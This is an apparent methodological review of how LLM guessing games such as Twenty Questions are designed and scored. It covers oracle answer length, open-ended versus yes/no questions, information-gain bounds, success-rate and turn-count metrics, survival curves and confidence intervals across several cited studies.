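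Suppose an oracle hasn't settled on any of eight listed objects and only has to keep its answers consistent. If the oracle is adversarial, a guesser that names the objects one by one gets seven "no" answers and needs eight turns, while a guesser that halves the list needs four. If the oracle is helpful, the first guesser wins on its first turn, because the oracle says yes to whatever it names, while the second still needs three. The helpful oracle therefore makes the worse strategy look better. The adversarial oracle removes luck, so it measures the worst case.

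An oracle with a fixed object can't go this far, because most yes/no questions about the object have only one true answer. It still has some freedom in how it answers. If the object is just small enough to hold, for example, the oracle may answer "Can you hold it?" with "yes" or "barely".

### How much an answer reveals

The oracle has much more freedom when it answers in free text, because it then also chooses how much to say. Suppose there are 64 equally likely objects and the guesser asks what the object is made of. If 16 of them are metal, the answer "metal" leaves 16 and gains 2 bits. If the oracle adds that the object is shiny, and half of the metal objects are, 8 remain and the gain is 3 bits. If it also mentions that people keep the object in the kitchen, perhaps 2 remain, for a gain of 5 bits. The guesser asked the same question each time. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

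In an example from Hutson and colleagues' paper, the guesser asks what material the object is made of, and the oracle replies, "It's shiny and metallic." Shininess is not a material, so the guesser has learned something it didn't ask about. Any measure of information gain based on the question and answer together will include this extra information in the question's score.

Longer answers from the oracle therefore raise the guesser's score, so answer length is a confound that is easily mistaken for skill at asking questions. Hutson and colleagues don't report how length affected the games, so the size of the effect in GuessingGame is unknown. The closest we have to a measurement is Qiao and colleagues' experiment, in which a description before the first question more than halved the length of GPT-4's winning games. That case is extreme, but it shows that how much the oracle reveals can matter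 more than most differences between guessers.

Using the same oracle for every guesser ensures that none gets a wordier oracle than another, but a guesser can still draw out longer answers by asking broader questions. This may be a real skill or a way of relying on the oracle to supply extra information, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Scores from games with different oracles are even harder to compare, because some models tend to write more than others.

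Besides restricting the length of the answers, a designer could prepare them in advance, as Huang and colleagues do in a medical task. The guesser asks about a patient in free text, and the oracle looks for a matching entry in a list of prepared questions and answers. It returns the prepared answer if it finds a match and "Not sure" otherwise, so one guesser can't get a longer answer than another to the same question.

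The drawback is that the oracle can match a question to the wrong entry. The researchers checked 200 of its responses by hand and judged 7% to be clear mismatches and 5% borderline. For example, it treated a question about the type of hair loss as a question about whether the hair loss had lasted less than a year. Clear mismatches made up 5% of the responses to GPT-5 and 9% of those to the larger Qwen model. The sample is too small to confirm this difference, but if it is real, the oracle's error rate depends partly on which model is asking.

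### Oracles that choose their own object

In all of these games, the oracle is told what the object is. People who play Twenty Questions casually with a chatbot usually ask it to choose a secret object itself. This creates a separate problem, because the model may not stick to one object.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested this with four models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning. Each model saw ten numbers or ten named things, secretly chose one, and answered another model's yes/no questions about it. For the named things, it also had a list of their properties, so it didn't need to rely on its own knowledge to answer. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which item it had chosen, so this question never appeared in the main game.

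In nearly every game, the model changed its stated choice at least once. With numbers, GPT-4o changed its choice on 43% of turns, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, changed it on every turn. With named things, the rates ranged from 11% to 38%. Random word selection is unlikely to be the main cause, since Luo and colleagues set the answering models' temperature to 0 wherever they could. However, the samples are small. The published percentages are consistent with about 20 games with numbers and 40 with named things for most models, and many of these games shared their opening turns. The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026.

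The guesser often cannot notice when the oracle changes its chosen item. GPT-4o's answers never contradicted one another in any of its games, even as its stated choice moved from one item to another. If the answers so far fit both a panda and a polar bear, the model can switch between them without saying anything false. Other models did contradict themselves, including DeepSeek-V3.1 without extended reasoning, which did so in 81% of its games with numbers.

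Calling this a change of mind may be misleading. The model's choice appears nowhere in the conversation, which is its main record of the game. It may never have settled on an item before the researchers asked, and may have just named one that fitted the answers so far. The experiment can't distinguish a choice that drifts from one that was never made. Either way, the guesser is playing with an oracle that has no fixed object, like the one in the example with eight objects, so a win may mean only that the oracle agreed to a plausible guess.

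Luo and colleagues tried to fix the problem in Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, by training it with a penalty for departing from its first stated choice. The share of turns on which it changed its choice fell from 37% to 14%, but it still did so at least once in 95% of games and contradicted itself in all of them. A much simpler remedy is to include the chosen object in the text that the oracle sees at every turn. GuessingGame does this from the start, so its oracle doesn't have to remember its choice, though it may still describe the object incorrectly.

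## Open-ended questions compared with yes/no questions

A yes or a no divides the possibilities into two groups, while the answer to an open-ended question can single out one group among many. Suppose the guesser believes that an object must be metal, wood, plastic, glass or cloth, and that all five are equally likely. Its uncertainty about the material is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. "What is it made of?" removes all of that uncertainty, whichever material the oracle names. "Is it metal?" also removes all 2.32 bits if the answer is yes, but a no leaves four materials and gains only 0.32 bits. Since a yes comes only one time in five, the closed question has an expected information gain of

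(1/5 × 2.32) + (4/5 × 0.32) = 0.72 bits

Hutson and colleagues use the same two questions to explain why open-ended questions work better. They claim that "Is it metal?" is informative only if the answer is yes, but a no still rules out metal. A no gains 0.32 bits here, and if half of the likely objects were metal, it would gain a full bit, as much as a yes. They also write that an open-ended question is guaranteed to bring in something new, but a guesser that already knows the object is wooden learns little by asking about the material, and an oracle whose object is "container" may reply that the material could be almost anything.

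"Is it either metal or wood?" is a better closed question than "Is it metal?", with an expected gain of 0.97 bits. A guesser that keeps splitting the materials this evenly needs 2.4 questions on average to find the right one. The open-ended question therefore saves 1.4 turns on average, but it gives the same total information. For example, a guesser that asks about metal, wood and plastic in turn and gets its first yes at plastic gains 0.32, 0.42 and 1.58 bits, which add up to the same 2.32 bits as the open-ended question.

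### How much an answer can carry

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RE-SEARCH*, study a game in which a model tries to work out the main idea of a research paper, and they prove a general limit for such games. If the guesser has no inside knowledge of the target when it chooses its questions, and each answer is one of |A| possible answers, then T answers carry at most

T × log₂ |A| bits

The limit is one bit per yes/no answer, or 1.58 bits if the oracle can also say "unknown", as it can in their game. Wrong answers lower the limit. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the board game Battleship in which one player asks another about the positions of hidden ships. By the paper's formula, even the best question yields only 0.53 bits if one in ten yes/no answers is wrong.

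The answer to an open-ended question can carry well over one bit, the limit for a yes/no question. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024), an earlier paper on Battleship, gives the example of asking where the top-left corner of the red ship is. On a 36-tile board, that question has at most 36 possible answers, so the answer can carry up to 5.17 bits. For free-text answers, the limit is so high that it hardly matters. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 17 bits per token (a word or part of a word). This figure treats all tokens as equally likely, so real sentences carry much less.

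A yes/no question yields at most one bit of information, but a guesser that comes close to that limit can still do well. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, Potash (2026) showed six models a set of N opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and gave them exactly log₂ N yes/no questions to find the target. They could be sure of winning only if every question split the remaining paragraphs in half. Judging by how evenly the answers divided between yes and no, two of the six models gained a full bit per question. They were also the only two that divided the paragraphs by title, much like the alphabet questions that Cui and colleagues saw. Across the six models, information per question correlated strongly with win rate (r = 0.88).

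### The results in GuessingGame

Hutson and colleagues tested Llama with closed questions only, in addition to the standard condition, which allows both kinds of question, and the forced-open condition. The last column gives the share of questions that were actually open-ended.

| Guesser | Condition | Success rate | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Closed only | 32.1% | Not reported |
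| Llama 3.3 70B | Standard | 39.4% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Forced-open | 97.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | Standard | 64.1% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | Forced-open | 98.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Standard | 74.1% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Forced-open | 87.3% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Forced-open with repeat limit | 97.7% | 59.8% |

Llama's first two conditions differ by 7.3 percentage points, or about 63 games out of 858, which is too large to plausibly be chance. But 94.1% of Llama's questions in the standard condition were closed, so this isn't really a comparison of closed with open-ended questions. If we count each lost game as 50 turns, an average game in that condition lasted about 40 turns and contained two or three open-ended questions. Those few questions may have been very useful, or something else may have differed between the conditions. Hutson and colleagues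 don't print the instructions for the closed-only games, so readers can't check whether anything else changed.

The forced-open condition made a much larger difference. Llama lost about 520 games in the standard condition and 22 in the forced-open condition, and GPT-4o's losses fell from about 308 to 13. Llama went from last place to well ahead of Gemini. Llama also improved, though by less, in forced-open games where it could ask about only one type of property.

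Models can succeed with closed questions. In the standard setting, GPT-4o asked almost nothing else and won 64.1% of its games, far more than Llama, whose questions were slightly more varied.

### How open the forced-open games were

A guesser can follow the forced-open rule perfectly and still ask some closed questions, because it may make direct guesses and must make one to win. The shares in the table therefore can't reach 100%. Llama's forced-open games contained about seven open-ended and three closed questions on average, and GPT-4o's contained five or six open-ended and two closed. That is roughly what one would expect of guessers that asked open-ended questions until they had a good idea of the object and then guessed. (These averages, like those for Gemini below, combine the published shares with the success rates and game lengths.)

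Gemini's games lasted 18 turns on average and contained about four open-ended questions and 14 closed ones. It asked nearly as many open-ended questions as GPT-4o, but followed them with many closed ones. Hutson and colleagues suggest that guessers turn to direct guesses when their early open-ended questions don't identify the object, but they don't report how many of Gemini's closed questions were direct guesses and how many broke the rule. The checker labels only a question's type and has no instructions for catching closed questions that break the rule.

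If most of the 14 were direct guesses, Gemini followed the rule but had trouble working out the object from what it had learned. If most were questions like "Is it metal?", it largely ignored the rule. Either way, 87.3% is not the success rate of a guesser that relied on open-ended questions, so we can't conclude from it that such questions help Gemini less than they help the other two.

Losing can also lower the share of open-ended questions, because a guesser that can't find the object fills its many remaining turns with guesses. But lost games can't explain all of the difference. Even if Gemini had asked all its open-ended questions in games it won, they would have made up only 38% of the questions in those games.

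When Hutson and colleagues added a repeat limit that banned two questions of the same type in a row, Gemini's share of open-ended questions rose to 59.8% and its success rate to 97.7%, about the same as Llama's. This fits the idea that Gemini gains as much as Llama from open-ended questions when it asks them. But the repeat limit also prevents consecutive direct guesses, and that alone could have raised the success rate.

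### A puzzle in the reported gains

Hutson and colleagues also compare the formats by average information gain in the standard condition, expressed in standard deviations from the overall average. On one of their two measures, open-ended questions scored +0.12 and closed questions −0.12. On the other, the scores were +0.03 and −0.03.

These can't be deviations from an average in which every question counts equally. In such an average, the two deviations have to cancel out once each is multiplied by its share of the questions. Here they don't:

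(0.059 × 0.12) + (0.941 × −0.12) = −0.106

Since 94.1% of the questions were closed, their average must be very close to the overall average. If open-ended questions were 0.12 standard deviations above the overall average, closed questions would be less than 0.01 below it. Equal and opposite figures make sense if the researchers measured from the midpoint between the two formats. The gap between the formats would then be 0.24 standard deviations, which is small compared with a rise in success rate from 39.4% to 97.4%.

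### Questions about things that aren't there

*Asking More Informative Questions for Grounded Retrieval* (Keh, Chiu and Fried, 2023) had already compared the two formats in a different game. Both players see the same set of photographs, and the guesser has to identify the one the other player has in mind. The guesser combines several models. GPT-4 turns captions of the photographs into possible questions, and a model that answers questions about images estimates how likely each answer would be for each photograph. The guesser then asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

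Open-ended questions led to what Keh and colleagues call presupposition errors, which closed questions had largely avoided. "What is the dog eating?" assumes there is a dog. If there isn't one, the question has no right answer, but the image model often gave a confident answer anyway. In one game, the target photograph showed a dessert, and the guesser asked what was next to the knife. There was no knife, but the answering model said "cake", and the guesser chose the wrong photograph.

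Keh and colleagues allowed for questions that don't apply to every photograph. Before scoring a question, their guesser checks which photographs it applies to by asking the image model simpler questions, such as "Is there a dog?" If the question doesn't apply to the target, the other player can reply "No Answer", which the guesser treats as evidence for the photographs without a dog.

Each entry in the table covers 80 games between models for sets of 10 and 30 for sets of 100. Similar photographs share a main subject, such as food.

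| Photographs | Closed questions | Open-ended, without the two steps | Open-ended, with the two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 chosen at random | 78% correct, 3.8 turns | 95% correct, 1.4 turns | 93% correct, 1.6 turns |
| 10 similar | 69% correct, 3.6 turns | 81% correct, 2.7 turns | 83% correct, 2.5 turns |
| 100 similar | 73% correct, 13.4 turns | 73% correct, 9.6 turns | 83% correct, 3.8 turns |

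With ten random photographs, the two steps made little difference, because one general question about the main subject was often enough to identify the photograph. They made the most difference with 100 similar photographs, where games were longer and the errors had more time to build up. Open-ended questions also did better than yes/no questions when people answered them. With ten random photographs, accuracy was 83% for open-ended questions and 73% for yes/no questions, and games averaged 1.7 turns instead of 3.3, though there were only 40 games in each condition.

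How useful a question is can depend on the game. Keh and colleagues told GPT-4 never to ask what something was made of, because that is often impossible to tell from a photograph. In GuessingGame, the oracle can usually answer that question because it has access to the object's identity. If the guesser asks what the handle is made of and the object has no handle, the oracle has to detect the false assumption, but it can then reply in free text that there is no handle, so it doesn't need a separate "No Answer" option.

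Unanswerable questions are still a problem in practical work. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that in software engineering tasks, the share of answerable questions fell as the number of clarifying questions rose. Results tended to be better when a higher share of the questions was answerable, but asking more questions did not consistently help.

### Multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice question can provide more than one bit of information while still limiting the oracle to a fixed set of answers. In *CA-BED*, Arnould, Aziz and colleagues (2026) tested such questions with DeepSeek-V3.2 as both guesser and oracle. Their method keeps a probability for every item on a candidate list. At each turn it compares three possible questions by looking two questions ahead, and it stops when one item reaches a probability of 80%. In the basic version, all questions are closed. In the version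 with "answer planning", the guesser writes several possible answers along with each question, which are supposed not to overlap.

In Twenty Questions with a list of 111 animals, objects, places and foods, answer planning raised accuracy from 82.9% to 89.2% and cut the average game from 12.8 turns to 8.8. In 100 murder mysteries with five suspects each, accuracy fell from 46% to 38%. Arnould and colleagues found that the guesser often couldn't come up with mutually exclusive answers. For example, a suspect might have been both in the garden and with the victim. If the guesser offers these as separate answers, the answerer can pick only one, and the guesser may wrongly count that choice as evidence against the other.

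Both differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Based on the published percentages, the guesser won about 92 of 111 games with closed questions and 99 with multiple-choice questions, a difference of seven games, and the other difference was eight mysteries. The evidence that multiple-choice questions shortened the games is much stronger. Arnould and colleagues also adapted an earlier planning method so that an answer made items less likely instead of eliminating them. With closed questions alone, this method reached 90.1% accuracy in Twenty Questions, in 12.8 turns on average. Closed questions could therefore match the accuracy of multiple-choice questions, but took more turns.

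Even the shorter games required less than one bit per turn, the most a yes/no answer can provide. Identifying one of 111 items takes log₂ 111 = 6.79 bits, or an average of 0.53 bits per turn over 12.8 turns and 0.77 over 8.8. In this game, multiple-choice questions made up for inefficient yes/no questions but did not outperform what ideal yes/no questions could have achieved.

### Better questions or fuller answers

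The forced-open instruction may have led the guessers to ask better questions, about material and function instead of one country of origin after another. It may also just have made the oracle's answers more informative. Keh and colleagues concede that part of their own improvement probably came from the other player giving more comprehensive information.

Fuller answers must be at least part of the explanation in GuessingGame, because two of the guessers won faster than closed questions allow. Llama found about 836 of the 858 objects in the forced-open condition, in 8.3 turns on average. If the oracle gave only a plain yes or no each turn, even a perfect guesser with the full list would need at least log₂ 836 = 9.71 turns on average to find that many. GPT-4o found about 845 objects in under 7 turns on average, when the minimum for plain answers is 9.72. The oracle's replies must therefore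 have carried more than one bit per turn on average. (This comparison is not in Hutson and colleagues' paper.)

Four yes/no answers can distinguish at most 16 photographs, but Keh and colleagues' guesser picked the right photograph out of 100 in 83% of games, after an average of 3.8 questions.

Llama lost so many standard games because it chose its questions badly, not because each answer was limited to one bit. A good guesser needs far fewer than the 50 closed questions Llama had. Closed questions are harder to choose well because the guesser has to think of a possible answer before asking about it. To ask "Is it metal?", it has to think of metal, and to ask efficiently, it has to judge how likely metal is. It can ask "What is it made of?" without doing either, because the oracle names the material.

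Gao and colleagues found that coming up with possibilities was a serious obstacle in their game, in which a model gets up to 100 yes/no questions to work out a paper's main idea. In one experiment, they gave the models a survey of possible approaches that included the idea. Many models that never came up with the idea on their own recognized it within a few questions when it was in the survey, and the weaker models gained most. An open-ended question in GuessingGame may help in a similar way, because the reply can contain a property that the guesser would not have thought to ask about.

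On this account, the forced-open guesser does better because its choice of question is easier and the oracle's answers do some of the narrowing down, not because it has become better at choosing questions. Asking open-ended questions is a sensible way to question someone who knows the answer, but it tells us less about whether a model can narrow down a set of possibilities by itself. The forced-open instructions also leave out the ban on asking "What is the object?", so some of the gain could come from questions that asked for the answer too directly.

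### How to separate the two explanations

An experiment could vary the questions and the answers independently:

| | Restricted answers | Fuller answers |
|---|---|---|
| Closed questions | Yes or no | Yes or no, plus one other fact about the object |
| Open-ended questions | One property from a fixed list | Free text |

If most of the gain comes from fuller answers, Llama should do much better with closed questions when the oracle adds a fact to each reply, and forced-open games should lose much of their lead when answers are restricted. If the gain comes mainly from better choices of what to ask about, forced-open games should keep their lead even with restricted answers, and added facts should help less with closed questions.

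Every guesser in such an experiment should also get equally detailed instructions on how to ask, because a change in procedure can help even without new information. Rinberg and colleagues had a small model try to improve its answers to test problems by asking a larger model ten yes/no questions. They then repeated the procedure with the small model answering its own questions. On one set of school mathematics problems, the small model corrected 23.3% of its initial wrong answers with the larger model's help and 19.1% without it. Most of the improvement therefore required no information from the larger model.

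Limiting the length of answers would not be enough, because a short answer can contain a lot of information. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2017), in *Question Asking as Program Generation*, studied the questions people asked in a game of Battleship where every question had to have a one-word answer. They point out that the most informative question is often unnatural, such as asking for the length of the red ship plus ten times the length of the blue ship plus a hundred times the length of the purple ship. An answer of 243 gives all three lengths. If each ship is equally likely to be two, three or four tiles long, this provides 4.75 bits, three times as much as asking for one length. Grand and colleagues allow only yes or no because, they note, a player could otherwise spell out the position of every ship in a single made-up "word".

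It would be more exact to count the bits in each answer. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, do this in another game about research ideas. The guesser writes a multiple-choice question and states the probability p of each answer before a second model, which knows the idea, selects one. The guesser then pays

−log₂ p bits

for the selected answer, so it pays little for an answer it expected and a lot for a surprising one. In one of their examples, the guesser gives computer vision a probability of 0.30 as the field of the paper and pays 1.74 bits when that turns out to be right. The best single model they tested, Claude Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits to recover the main idea of a recent paper.

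With the five equally likely materials, any answer to "What is it made of?" would count as 2.32 bits, while an answer to "Is it metal?" would count as 2.32 bits for a yes and 0.32 for a no. Researchers could then compare open-ended and closed games after equal numbers of bits instead of turns. If the forced-open lead disappeared, it would have come from the extra information per turn. If it remained, the guesser would have been getting more relevant information or making better use of it.

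This method also has weaknesses. A useless question carries no penalty if the guesser is already sure of the answer, so researchers would still have to count turns to notice wasted ones. The penalty also depends on the probabilities that the guesser states, and Gao and colleagues object that the resulting score partly reflects how a model reports probabilities. The guesser also has to write answers that cover the possibilities without overlapping, and answer planning had difficulty with this in the murder mysteries. Questions about materials would present the same difficulty, since an abacus is made of both wood and beads.

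## Success rate and number of questions

Hutson and colleagues score each guesser with two numbers. If a guesser plays N games and S is the set of games it wins, its success rate is

SR = |S| / N

and its average number of questions is

ANQ = (1/|S|) × Σ Tᵢ, summed over the games i in S

where Tᵢ is the number of turns in game i, including the winning guess. In the standard condition, Llama won 338 of its 858 games, a success rate of 39.4%, and took 23.3 questions on average in those 338.

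The success rate counts a win on turn 3 the same as a win on turn 50, and a loss when the guesser was about to win the same as a loss when it had no idea. The average number of questions measures speed but excludes the 520 games that Llama lost. It also doesn't show how much the won games differed in length. The published margin of ±1.36 questions implies a standard deviation of about 13, so many wins came more than ten turns earlier or later than the average.

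### Why a weak guesser can look fast

Suppose two guessers each play 100 games, half with easy objects and half with hard ones. Both find every easy object in 10 questions. The stronger guesser also finds every hard object, in 30 questions each, while the weaker one finds none. The stronger guesser then averages 20 questions per won game and the weaker one 10, although the weaker one was never faster on any object. Its average is lower because it lost all the hard games, and the average leaves out losses.

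The results in *AFFORDANCE20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) show this pattern. The hidden objects come from the same list as in GuessingGame, but instead of naming the object, the guesser sees eight things an object might do, such as pierce or conduct heat, and must work out which one applies. It may ask up to 20 closed questions about physical properties, and a wrong answer loses the game. Of the 15 models tested, Nvidia's Nemotron-9B had the lowest success rate, 14.9%, compared with 12.5% for picking at random. It also had the lowest average number of turns in won games, 8.6, so a ranking by speed alone would put it first. The most successful model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, won 45.9% of its games and averaged 18.5 turns.

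### Counting the lost games

The simplest correction is to count each lost game at the turn limit. For GuessingGame, the average over all games is then

SR × ANQ + (1 − SR) × 50

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published figures. (Hutson and colleagues do not give these averages themselves.)

| Guesser and condition | Success rate | Average over won games | Average over all games |
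|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, standard | 39.4% | 23.3 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 64.1% | 20.1 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, standard | 74.1% | 16.5 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, location questions only | 18.4% | 24.5 | 45.3 |

The three models stay in the same order, but the gaps grow. Llama seems only about three questions slower than GPT-4o if we look at won games, and almost nine slower if we look at all of them. The location-only condition changes most. Its average of 24.5 looks close to Llama's usual 23.3, but Llama won fewer than half as many games with location questions alone, and over all games the difference is almost six questions. (The paper gives the 24.5 a margin of ±9.40, which must be a misprint, because 158 won games of at most 50 turns can't produce a margin above 4.)

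These averages understate how many questions the guessers needed, because they would have needed more than 50 turns to win the games they lost, if they could have won them at all. The averages also depend on the 50-turn limit, so they can't be compared with averages from games with a 20-turn limit.

Other researchers publish an average over all games, which can confuse readers who expect an average over won games only. Pedrozo and colleagues report that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, without reasoning or a list, took 29.13 turns on average in their city game. The limit was 30 turns and the model won only 10% of its games, so the average mostly reflects losses. These figures imply that its won games lasted about 21 turns on average. Tsaknakis and colleagues' "average stop turn" also counts each failed game as 20 turns, the limit in their game.

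The correction works less well in AFFORDANCE20Q. Counting each loss as 20 turns gives Nemotron-9B an average of 18.3 turns and Gemini 2.5 Pro an average of 19.3, so the worst model still has the better average. Gemini's wins took almost all of the available turns, so a loss counts as hardly worse than a typical win.

Any single number that combines winning with speed has a similar weakness. *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a score that falls with the logarithm of the winning turn. With the usual formula, a win on turn r earns 1/log₂(r + 1), which is 0.33 for turn 7 and 0.25 for turn 15. GPT-4o averaged 0.24 in the paper's version of Twenty Questions. A guesser could get that score by winning every game on turn 16 or 17, or by winning 73% of its games on turn 7 and losing the rest.

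### The share solved by each turn

A curve avoids having to choose one number. Let F(t) be the share of all games that the guesser has won by turn t. In GuessingGame, F(50) is the success rate, and F(20) would show how many games the guesser would have won under a 20-turn limit, provided that it played the same way. The average over all games is also contained in the curve, since it equals

Σ [1 − F(t)], summed from t = 0 to t = 49

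The median game length is the turn at which F(t) reaches 50%. It doesn't depend on how one counts lost games, but it exists only if the guesser wins at least half of all games. In the standard condition, GPT-4o and Gemini have a median but Llama does not.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a study ends before every patient has recovered. They know only that the remaining patients need longer than the study lasted, so they treat those cases as cut off instead of guessing when those patients would have recovered, and they draw a survival curve. For guessing games, the curve would show the share of games still unsolved after each turn. When every unsolved game runs to the same limit, as in GuessingGame, the survival curve is 1 − F(t).

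The method becomes more useful when games stop at different times. Suppose a guesser wins four of ten games by turn 10, a computer fault stops another at turn 15, and the guesser wins two of the remaining five on turn 20. After turn 10, 6/10 of the games are unsolved. On turn 20, three of the five games still running stay unsolved, so the unsolved share falls to 6/10 × 3/5, or 36%, and the estimated share solved is 64%. Counting the interrupted game as a loss would give 60%, and leaving it out would give 67%.

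Treating an interrupted game as unfinished in a survival analysis is only fair if the interruption had nothing to do with how the game was going. In AFFORDANCE20Q, the checker ends a game after rejecting three questions in a row, which happened in 36.4% of the games played by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Jiang and colleagues count these games as losses, giving a success rate of 22.8%. Excluding them would raise it to 35.8%. The lower figure includes the model's trouble with the rules, while the higher one is a better measure of how it plays when it follows them. A game that ends with a wrong answer is a definite loss, so the analysis should not treat it as unfinished.

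Hutson and colleagues do use a survival model, but to relate information gain to game length. They don't publish curves that compare the guessers.

### Cautious and hasty guessers

Two guessers that learn the same things at the same speed can still get different scores if one waits longer before answering.

| Measure | Cautious guesser, which keeps confirming | Hasty guesser, which answers too early |
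|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Suffers only if the turns run out | Suffers a little if a wrong guess costs a turn, and a lot if it ends the game |
| Average over won games | Looks slow | Looks fast if wrong guesses end the game, because those games drop out |
| Share solved by each turn | Rises late but may end high | Rises early, but levels off low if wrong guesses end the game |
| Best guess recorded outside the dialogue | Gets credit once it has the right answer | Also gets credit for lucky guesses |

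Arnould and colleagues tested both extremes in their 20-turn game with a list of 111 items. One planning method ruled out every item that conflicted with an answer and stopped when one was left. It won 60.4% of its games and took 7.2 turns on average. Their adapted version only made conflicting items less likely, so it could never be completely certain. When it had to be completely certain before stopping, it won 89.2% of its games and took 19.8 turns on average. Lowering the required certainty to 80% gave the 90.1% and 12.8 turns mentioned earlier.

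The second version's success rate is nearly as high as the third's, although it wasted seven turns per game. The first version is the fastest, averaging 12.2 turns against 13.1 for the third even if we count its losses as 20 turns. Arnould and colleagues report the success rate, the average over all games and the average over won games, so readers can compare both success and speed. The first version ended some games too early, and one misleading answer could also make it eliminate the right item.

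Asking for a guesser's best guess after every turn lets a designer separate what it has worked out from its decision to answer. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, do this in a yes/no game with no list of candidates. They record a guess before the first question and after each of the 20 turns, and keep these guesses out of the conversation, so guessing doesn't use up a turn or give the guesser information. They plot the share of 100 targets for which the current guess is right. A cautious guesser gets credit as soon as it has the answer, even if it keeps asking questions. The guess before the first question shows how often the model can succeed without asking anything. This baseline can be very important outside guessing games. Huang and colleagues found that on an earlier medical benchmark, a 30-billion-parameter model chose the right answer in roughly 60–70% of cases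 from the initial information alone.

Tsaknakis and colleagues end the game at the first correct guess, so a lucky guess counts as a success even if the guesser would have guessed differently on the next turn. In Choudhury and colleagues' curve, a guesser that is right after turn 9 but wrong after turn 12 gets credit at turn 9 but not at turn 12.

In *GameArena* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024), people think of an object and a model tries to find it with up to 20 yes/no questions. After the game, the researchers replay the conversation to the model and, for each round, ask for a ranked list of the objects it considers possible. They measure the round in which the right object first appears and its final rank. If the object is at the top of the list long before the model guesses it, the model was cautious. An early appearance near the bottom of a long list means much less.

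None of these methods can distinguish a lucky guess from a justified one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, give the example of an object that is human-made, found indoors, common in living rooms and larger than a book. The correct answer is "television", but "sofa" also fits the description. To build their set of conversations, they therefore asked the guesser for its answer and whether other answers were still plausible. A conversation ended only when the guesser was right and judged that no other answer fitted.

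That extra condition stops a hasty guesser from getting credit too soon, but it relies on the guesser's own judgment, which can be poor. On the yes/no conversations in the same study, Llama 3.1 70B was right 34% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 60 percentage points on average. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem in their logic, mathematics and gene tasks, where the rules determine whether the answers so far leave only one solution. They call this final sufficiency and score it separately from whether the final answer is right. The models they tested often stopped before they had enough information. An open-ended game has no complete set of rules or candidates, so nobody can apply the same test exactly.

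### How precise the published figures are

Hutson and colleagues give each success rate a 95% confidence interval. For a success rate p over N games, the margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

With p = 0.394 and N = 858, the margin comes to 3.3 percentage points, which matches the published figure. It measures the chance variation from drawing 858 objects from a larger supply of similar objects and playing each one once.

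The 3.3-point margin doesn't measure how much the result would change if Llama played the same 858 objects again. A second run would give exactly the same success rate if Llama always found only the same 338 objects. If it had a 39.4% chance with every object, the rate would vary by the full 3.3 points. The actual variation is probably somewhere in between, and only repeated runs could measure it. Pedrozo and colleagues play each of their 40 cities three times for this reason. Arnould and colleagues also use three random seeds per target, but they publish intervals as wide as those for one game per target. This is sensible because three games about the same object provide less information than three games about different ones.

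The margin also leaves out the effects of choices that stayed fixed throughout, such as the prompt's wording and the oracle. Hu and colleagues reduce the problem of prompt wording by writing five system prompts for each game and picking one at random for each session. When Jiang and colleagues replaced their usual oracle, Qwen3-14B, with GPT-5 for six guessers, success rates changed by 1.5 points on average and by 2.6 at most, and the ranking stayed the same. Their oracle had a written description of each object and could answer only yes or no, which probably made the effect of changing it smaller than it would be in GuessingGame.

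For comparing two conditions, the published intervals are wider than necessary. The gap of 7.3 points, or about 63 objects, between Llama's standard and closed-only games has a margin of 4.5 points if we treat the two sets of games as unrelated. But both conditions used the same objects, so a paired comparison can ignore the objects that Llama found in both conditions or in neither. If b objects were found only in the first condition and c only in the second, the difference is (b − c)/N and its margin is about

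1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

If b is 113 and c is 50, the difference is still 63 objects, but the margin shrinks to 2.9 points. These two numbers are invented, because the published tables give only totals. The comparison becomes more precise as the overlap grows between the objects that are hard in one condition and those that are hard in the other.

Pairing would also help with question counts. One could compare how many questions two guessers needed on only the objects that both found, so that neither gains an advantage from losing its hardest games. That comparison would leave out the objects that only one of them found, so it would have to appear alongside the success rates.

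### Human players

Four people also played GuessingGame: two of the paper's authors and two unpaid volunteers who hadn't seen the task before. Each played 40 games with the usual limit of 50 turns.

| Players | Success rate | Average over won games | Average over all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 96.3% | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| Two volunteers | 88.8% | 9.24 | 13.8 |

The last column again counts each loss as 50 turns and is not in the paper. Both pairs did much better than any of the three models in the standard condition, and the authors did about as well as Llama in the forced-open condition. This shows that some people, including two with no experience of the task, can play the game well, but it is weak evidence about how well people play in general.

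The number of games is one reason. The authors lost three of their 80 games and the volunteers lost nine, a difference that could be luck. Hutson and colleagues give the authors' success rate a margin of ±2.5 points, but 80 games that each end in a win or a loss should give about ±4.2. Even that margin is misleading, since it puts the upper end above 100%. The Wilson interval, which Arnould and colleagues use, avoids this and runs from 89.5% to 98.7%.

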